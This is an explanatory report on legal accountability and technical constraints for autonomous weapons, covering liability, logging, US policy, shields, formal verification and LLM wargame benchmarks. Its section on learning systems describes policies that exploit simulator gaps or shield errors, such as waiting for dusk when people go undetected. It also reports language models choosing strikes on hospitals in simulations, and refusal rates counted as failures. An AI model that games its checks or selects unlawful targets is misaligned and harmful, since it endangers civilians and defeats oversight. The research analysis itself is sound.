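The military investigation found the attack unintentional and concluded that it was not a war crime. Sixteen people received administrative punishments and nobody faced prosecution. People chose and fired at this target, so a terrible result can occur without criminal guilt even when no autonomous weapon is involved. An autonomous weapon could make such cases more common, because its programmers, testers and commanders may never meet, and each may assume that another has checked for errors.

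### States and liability without fault

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles set no general requirement of intent or negligence. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of people in its armed forces and liable to pay compensation if the case demands it. The people who launch an autonomous weapon are members of those forces, so a state could hardly avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

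Some obligations, such as the terror ban, contain a mental element, while others require only reasonable effort. If a force took every feasible precaution and its weapon still misidentified a bus, the state could argue that it broke no rule and therefore owes nothing.

Victims also have trouble making a claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had wronged Germany by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes, because states are immune from such suits in foreign courts. A victim's family usually has to rely on its own government to raise the matter, or on voluntary payments.

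In 2016 the American lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for "war torts", serious breaches of IHL by autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Similarly, a 1972 convention makes a state that launches a satellite absolutely liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground. Liability for war torts would compensate families without requiring proof of a guilty mind, and it would give states a reason to buy more reliable weapons.

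It would not express blame, though, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. If it covered only unlawful attacks, the family would still have to prove a breach. Drake finds war torts, administrative penalties and military justice all flawed. Saxon is more optimistic about state responsibility and wants it to complement prosecutions, partly because state duties can apply before people have died, while criminal trials come afterwards.

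### The responsibility advisor

Since guilt depends on what people knew and intended, a weapon's designers can make it easier or harder to prove. The designers of the ethical governor combined it with a component meant to make it easier. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor", which explains to an operator what the weapon may do and requires him to accept responsibility before it can leave. Their prototype ran within mission-planning software. Authorising a mission works like this:

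1. The operator confirms that he has had the necessary training and understands the prohibitions. The system checks the date of the training and shows any changes since then, which he must accept in writing.
2. It displays every obligation that authorises lethal force, with an explanation and a justification. He can ask for more detail, and he must accept each one by ticking a box.
3. It retrieves similar past missions with ethicists' opinions of them, and he acknowledges that he has considered these.
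4. He gives the final authorisation.

The explanations have to cover how the weapon establishes military necessity, identifies combatants and judges whether a response is proportionate. The list does not include error rates, although a court would probably most want to know whether the operator had seen them. In the truck case, the operator could accept the obligation "engage armed trucks" without learning that one in twenty belongs to a farmer.

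The weapon cannot override the laws of war by itself. Arkin and colleagues follow Michael Walzer in letting a named person override them in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", which makes the laws a threshold constraint. That person must first receive a warning and accept responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code. They offer this system as an answer to Sparrow and Matthias. To address Matthias's point about learning machines, they exclude most machine learning from the ethical components and keep the rules fixed during a mission. They concede that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

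### Written directives in advance

Nobody can approve each decision of a weapon that reacts in milliseconds, or stay alert while a submarine drone spends weeks crossing an ocean. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders authorise such systems through an "advance control directive". Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out what treatment she wants if she later becomes unable to decide.

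Commanders would issue the directive after a long period of working with the system in development, training, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow the decisions of fast weapons and speed up those of slow ones so people could examine them at a human pace, with experts and without time pressure. A directive for the truck case might name the search area, set an expiry time, and require the weapon to hold fire if anyone is within blast range.

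The medical analogy has a weakness, because a patient decides about her own body, whereas a commander decides about other people, who have not consented. The directive therefore cannot make the attack acceptable the way consent makes surgery acceptable. It can at most show that someone with authority considered the situation beforehand and chose a response.

A directive could be strong evidence of what a commander accepted. If it allows a strike with an unidentified person beside the truck, it shows that whoever signed it accepted that risk before launch. If it does not cover that situation, the record is ambiguous, because the commander may have overlooked the possibility or preferred not to write it down. Devitt accepts that a directive may not fully explain a system's behaviour when something unplanned emerges, and she leaves the specific legal requirements to others.

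### What the records can prove

Suppose a weapon's log stores each report and refusal with the time, the confidence score and the name of the person on duty. Investigators can use it to prove that a warning appeared on a screen at 14:02 and that someone dismissed it at 14:03. They can also use it to clear people. If the display showed "no persons detected" while a civilian stood beside the truck, the operator had less reason to hold fire, and investigators should look at the sensor and the people who tested it.

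A log cannot prove that the operator understood what she read, though it can sometimes show that she had too little time to read it. If she ticked 60 boxes in three minutes, she spent an average of three seconds on each, too little time to read a paragraph of legal explanation. A commander who designed the procedure around a three-minute launch could not fairly rely on those ticks as evidence of her informed consent.

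The main danger of systems that ask people to accept responsibility is that a signature can make someone look responsible for things she had no power to change, such as the training data or the time allowed for a decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The operator is the easiest person to blame because her name is in the log beside the last decision, while the choice of a 90% threshold may be in the minutes of a meeting held years earlier.

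Drake argues that people tend to presume the machine is correct, and that even when it is wrong, acting against it carries greater personal consequences than doing nothing. If an operator had to accept personal blame every time she stopped an attack, she might let doubtful ones go ahead. A fairer design would require operators to accept blame only when they override the weapon's refusal to attack, and would let anyone stop the weapon without giving a reason.

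The records should also let investigators trace responsibility upwards, so they should include the test results, who approved the threshold, what the commander read before launch, and how long the operator had to decide. Someone outside the unit under investigation should keep them, since the people with the most to lose could otherwise delete them.

### The US directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and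 rules of engagement.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a commander's judgement before launch may be enough. It also doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. Many people inside the Pentagon had believed that the 2012 version banned autonomous weapons, according to War on the Rocks. The directive requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding, which leaves a record of who approved them. Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the revision doesn't adequately address accountability.

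President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December, which leaves the 2023 text in force.

The memorandum calls for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In a sentence about civil liberties and privacy, it also makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable at every level, but it does not specify who is accountable for an unlawful attack. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contains more continuity than change.

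Another clause affects the programmer by requiring the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system that American forces depend on. The clause would probably not affect a refusal that the armed forces themselves specified. But a manufacturer that wanted to add a stricter check of its own might need the government's agreement, and this would make the government more clearly responsible for the limits it chose.

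Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 repeats the phrase about human judgement and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a vote to open debate in the Senate failed on 14 July and that the House passed its own version on 22 July. The House bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department.

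In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them tools for identifying targets. Officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the monitoring guideline comes from a nonbinding memo. But a commander whose weapon nobody monitors may never learn how often it is wrong, and prosecutors would then find it hard to prove that he knew.

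## Constraints in systems that learn

The constraints described so far are mostly handwritten rules, but many newer systems learn how to behave. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulation, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually adjusts its policy, the function that selects an action in each situation. Because nobody writes the policy by hand, a ban has to be built in some other way.

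| Method | What the designers specify | Can it represent an absolute prohibition? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | maximise E[R − λN] | not with a finite λ |
| Limit on expected violations | maximise E[R] subject to E[N] ≤ d | only if d = 0 |
| Shield | carry out action *a* in situation *s* only if *a* is in Safe(*s*) | yes, within its model of the world |
| Training or instructing a language model | make lawful answers more probable | no |

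R is the total reward from a mission, N is the number of violations, and E is the average over many missions. The penalty for each violation is λ, the limit is d, and Safe(*s*) is the set of actions the shield allows.

### Penalties

A valuable enough target outweighs any finite penalty, as the first section explained. The penalty also determines how much risk a learned policy will take. Suppose that destroying the truck adds 10 points, killing a protected person subtracts 1,000, and holding fire scores 0. If a strike has probability p of killing a protected person, the best policy strikes whenever 10 is more than 1,000p, which is whenever the risk is below 1%. For a target worth 500, it strikes whenever the risk is below 50%.

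Raising the penalty lowers these figures but never brings them to zero. An infinite penalty would, but every policy with any chance of a violation would then score minus infinity, so the training software could not distinguish a policy that kills a protected person once in a million missions from one that does so on every mission.

A learner also responds only to the violations that its simulator records. If the simulator fails to detect people in doorways, strikes beside doorways earn the reward without the penalty, and training may produce a policy that favours such strikes. Rare cases can be missing from training. If a surrendering soldier appears on average in one simulated mission in 10,000, a training run of 5,000 missions has about a 61% chance of including none.

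### Limits on expected violations

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of such a task. It lists the situations, the actions, the rewards, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. A constrained Markov decision process adds a separate count of violations and limits the average count.

One common training method maximises E[R] − λ(E[N] − d), where R is the reward, N is the number of violations, d is the limit on their average and λ is the penalty per violation. The software raises λ while the average is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. The designers choose the limit and the software searches for the penalty that keeps the policy within it, so the designers don't have to decide how many trucks a life is worth.

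The limit applies only to the average number of violations per mission. If it is 0.01, a policy that commits one violation in every hundred missions complies, and so does one that commits a hundred violations in a single mission out of ten thousand. The limit also permits deliberate violations, even though the allowance is meant for unavoidable mistakes. If the only way to earn a reward on each mission is to attack a hospital, the best policy under this limit attacks the hospital on one mission in a hundred, at random, because that uses the whole allowance.

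A limit of zero on the average number of violations is an absolute prohibition, because the number cannot be negative and so its average is zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. But if almost every strike in the simulation carries some small risk to a protected person, the only policy that complies may be one that never fires. Testing also cannot confirm that a policy complies. For example, if 3,000 simulated missions contain no violations, testers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

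Designers could make the zero limit achievable by counting only attacks on people whom the weapon's software has labelled as protected. The ban would then be absolute only for people with that label, and would not protect anyone the software had wrongly failed to give it.

### Shields and normative supervisors

A shield is a separate program between the learned policy and the controls. The ethical governor occupies the same position, but a shield also looks ahead. Designers can calculate its list of allowed actions as follows:

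1. List the forbidden situations, such as a munition exploding beside a protected person.
2. Add every situation in which each available action could lead to one already on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.
4. In every other situation, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a situation on the list.

The shield allows any permitted action the policy proposes and replaces any other with a permitted one. It does not use the reward, so a target's value cannot change the result. Looking ahead also helps with the clash of absolute bans described in the section on deontic logic, where a munition in flight can no longer avoid hitting someone. The shield blocks the earlier action that would make this clash possible.

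Suppose a munition cannot change course in its last 10 seconds and is dangerous within 30 metres of the truck. If people in the model can run at 8 metres per second, someone could cover 80 metres in that time. The shield therefore diverts the munition unless every protected person is more than 110 metres from the truck. If the model includes civilian cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the distance grows to 280 metres. If it includes the possibility of an undetected family in the house, the shield never permits the strike. The designers therefore determine how cautious the shield is by choosing what can happen in its model.

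Some shields allow an action if its probability of causing a violation is below a set threshold. These permit more strikes, but they bring back the problem of small risks adding up over many attacks.

A normative supervisor is a similar program that checks each proposed action against explicit norms. In 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues built one with a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, the logic of ranked rules and exceptions described earlier. They tested it on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts. If every available move breaks a norm, the supervisor selects the least bad one. The game can then continue, but the supervisor has to rank violations, so the norms are no longer absolute in those cases.

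Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose checks of this kind for AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons. A register would tie each agent to a legally responsible person, and software would evaluate the agent's acts against machine-readable legal instruments, using the law in force at that moment. They list a formal specification and empirical validation among the open questions.

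A shield can also affect what the policy learns. If the shield corrects every forbidden proposal during training without penalising the policy, the policy may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, and it would be dangerous with the shield switched off. The policy might also learn to exploit the shield's errors. For example, if the shield fails to recognise people at dusk, attacks at dusk succeed more often, and a policy trained to maximise reward may learn to wait for dusk.

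### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input. A useful specification for a shield, or blocking program, might be that whenever the recognition software reports a protected person in range, the shield sends no command to fire. Proving this is feasible because a shield can be much smaller than the learned policy it restrains.

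Engineers could also prove that the policy has no other route to the firing command, that the program answers within a fixed time, and that a late or missing report has the same effect as a report of a protected person. The last property would prevent the system from treating a camera failure as evidence that the road is empty.

Every proof of this kind has the form A → G, meaning that the guarantee G holds if the assumptions A do. For a weapon, the assumptions would include at least these:

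- The sensors and recognition software report the people who are there and classify them correctly.
- People and vehicles behave as the model allows, for example by moving no faster than its top speed.
- The computer runs the program that the engineers verified, and nobody has altered it.
- The specification states the legal rule correctly.

If the recognition software misses someone, the proof still holds but does not protect that person. The canIdentify property in the naval researchers' mission plans contained a similar hidden assumption.

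Engineers can sometimes prove that slight noise will not change the label that recognition software gives a particular image. For an image x and classifier f, they prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount ε. But the original label may be wrong, and the proof does not cover a man turning sideways, which changes many pixels by more than ε. Engineers would need to prove that the label is "surrendering" exactly when the man is surrendering, and nobody can write that specification as a formula about pixels.

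The weapon can monitor some of the assumptions while it operates, but it cannot directly check whether it has failed to detect someone. It can check that images are arriving and that it can determine its own position, and hold fire if either check fails.

### Training and instructing language models

Large language models learn to predict the next word of a text. Developers then train them further on ratings of their answers, often by maximising this quantity:

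E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the rating of answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from the original π₀, and β controls how strongly training discourages this. Developers who give unlawful answers low ratings are adding another penalty. Users can also put rules in the prompt, which changes the probabilities of answers without changing the model.

Neither method rules an answer out. The model calculates a score z for each possible next word, and the probability of word i is exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σexp(zⱼ). This probability is above zero for any finite score, so training can make "attack the hospital" extremely unlikely but not impossible. A system that always selects the most probable word will give the same answer to the same prompt, but a different prompt may produce the forbidden answer. Excluding an option completely requires a separate program, called a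 shield, that deletes it from the list.

The written rules may also be incomplete. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a way to improve them automatically. The method takes a generated rule, creates a counterfactual situation with a yes-or-no question, and uses it to amend the rule to make it more general. It also adds the question to a set of test cases. This could expose gaps that drafters missed, but an amendment prompted by a hard case could also add an exception to a ban meant to be absolute.

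### Three language models in a simulated war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines how closely models keep to the law without a shield. It studies the targets selected by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, all of which are widely available.

In each simulation, one model controlled six invented nations in an aerial conflict that lasted 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Another component summarised the results and passed them to the nations for the next turn. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 for each model. Each model had ten simulations in each of three settings, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, with everything else unchanged.

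The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations. IHL has no dual-use category, since an object either is a military objective or is not, but Drinkall used the label for attacks that may be lawful and need particularly careful assessment. There were four measures:

- **Civilian Target Rate:** (1/R) × ΣCᵣ, where R is the number of simulations and Cᵣ is the number of civilian strikes in simulation r.
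- **Dual-use Target Rate:** (1/R) × ΣDᵣ, the same average for dual-use strikes.
- **Mean harm:** the average estimated civilian deaths per civilian or dual-use strike.
- **Maximum harm:** the estimate for the worst such strike in each simulation, averaged over the simulations.

The estimated death tolls were 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential city. Each figure was the average for three historical attacks.

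| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.03 to 4.91 | 0.41 to 2.59 | 0.11 to 1.69 |
| Simulations with a civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean harm, turns 1 to 4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean harm, turns 10 to 14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

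Every model attacked civilian targets in some simulations. Llama and Gemini were the only pair whose average number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount, although Llama was also significantly more likely than GPT-4o to make at least one. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. Llama's mean and maximum harm were significantly higher than GPT-4o's, but comparisons with Gemini were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The region made little difference, except that Gemini and Llama made more dual-use strikes outside the South China Sea.

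Average harm across all three models rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. If a weapon operates for a long time, a test of its first decision could therefore miss a later decline.

The rates per action were low. Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation. Random selection from the list would produce 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama, with 3.47, strongly avoided them. But with so many choices, two-thirds of its simulations still included at least one civilian strike.

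The study has important limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression. The simulation left out random events and uncertain information, the estimates of harm came from few cases, and there were no human players for comparison. The models could also select a hospital by name from a menu, whereas a weapon usually has to identify a building as a hospital.

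### Tests from 2026

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models applied the checklists to the answers and decided by majority vote. The compliance score is the number of lawful decisions divided by the number of times a legal constraint applied.

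| Model | Compliance | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three rows are probably the most relevant to autonomous weapons. The larger models ran in data centres, which a weapon without communications cannot reach. The small ones ran on a laptop, but they often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing Llama 3.2 3B to use less memory reduced its compliance to 7.5%. Even when compressed, the small models finished within five seconds in fewer than 15% of scenarios.

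Models that identified more of the applicable constraints complied more often. Li and colleagues infer that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint rather than knowingly breaking it. Asking five of the models to reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues call this a highly effective safeguard, but the best model still broke the rules 5.5% of the time.

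The top scores are less precise than they look. The three judges were also among the models tested. On 27 sample scenarios, two judges agreed with human experts 25 times and the third 23 times, so a judge's error rate could be as high as the best model's violation rate. A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. The three commercial models also refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict. This suggests that removing the names did not always hide which war it was, and a model that can identify a war may also have learned its outcome in training.

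*ARMOR 2025* (2026) measures how often models refuse legitimate questions about military doctrine, and it counts each refusal as a failure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused some about the law of neutrality. For a weapon, refusing to fire is the safe response. But if a model refuses to answer "is this building protected?", the surrounding program still doesn't know whether it is, so it needs to hold fire by default.

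Large models also have difficulty with the limits set by a robot's body and surroundings. *ARC* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found that every major model they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, violated at least 30% of constraints when it had to consider a robot's limitations, physics and images together.

These results come from written scenarios and simulations, not from fielded weapons, which might use a different model, extra training, a shield or no language model at all. Still, every model in both military simulations sometimes selected an option the law forbids, which shows that general training is a poor substitute for a separate check.

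### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding work on how to test autonomous weapons. In January 2024 it invited proposals for a two-year programme called ASIMOV, named after the science-fiction writer. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to measure the "ethical difficulty" of possible uses of autonomy and how ready systems are to perform in them. It does not build weapons or write their software, and it is separate from Google DeepMind's robot-safety benchmark of the same name.

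DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets targets for the benchmarks. Coverage is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can assess correctly, and its target rises from 80% in the first year to 95% in the second. Repeatability is how often a benchmark returns the correct level when details of a scenario change slightly, and its target rises from 68% to 95%. A benchmark could meet the first-year repeatability target while giving the wrong level in almost a third of trials.

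The programme concentrates on how weapons reason about difficult situations, not on how well they detect and classify objects. This helps researchers find the cause of a failure, but a weapon could score well for reasoning and still attack a surrendering soldier whom it failed to recognise as such. The benchmark's values also include adherence to the commander's intent, so the scoring has to deal with orders that conflict with the law. The second year was to include ethical dilemmas of this kind and perfidy.

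In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. It promised that the work would be public and the eventual tools open to anyone. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

DARPA does not seem to have published final coverage or repeatability scores. The most detailed public result is probably *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers from Kitware and other organisations. *REBAR* acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses the programme's five principles and its term "Autonomy Readiness Level". It breaks the principles into 135 things a simulator can check, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

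Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions such as rain and fog. A system that passes a check receives roughly that difficulty as its score. A group's score is the lowest score among the checks the system passed, and a separate confidence figure records the share it passed. In one example, a system that passes checks of difficulty 30 and 80 scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easier check, its score rises to 80 and its confidence falls to 50%. Anyone who read only the score would prefer the system that failed a check. For an absolute prohibition, a single failure should probably count as failing the whole group.

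Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment under 215 combinations of conditions. It classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in easy conditions. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The published description suggests that this happened because the drone needed a confident detection, views from several angles and a consistent label before engaging a target, but did not have to check for people nearby.
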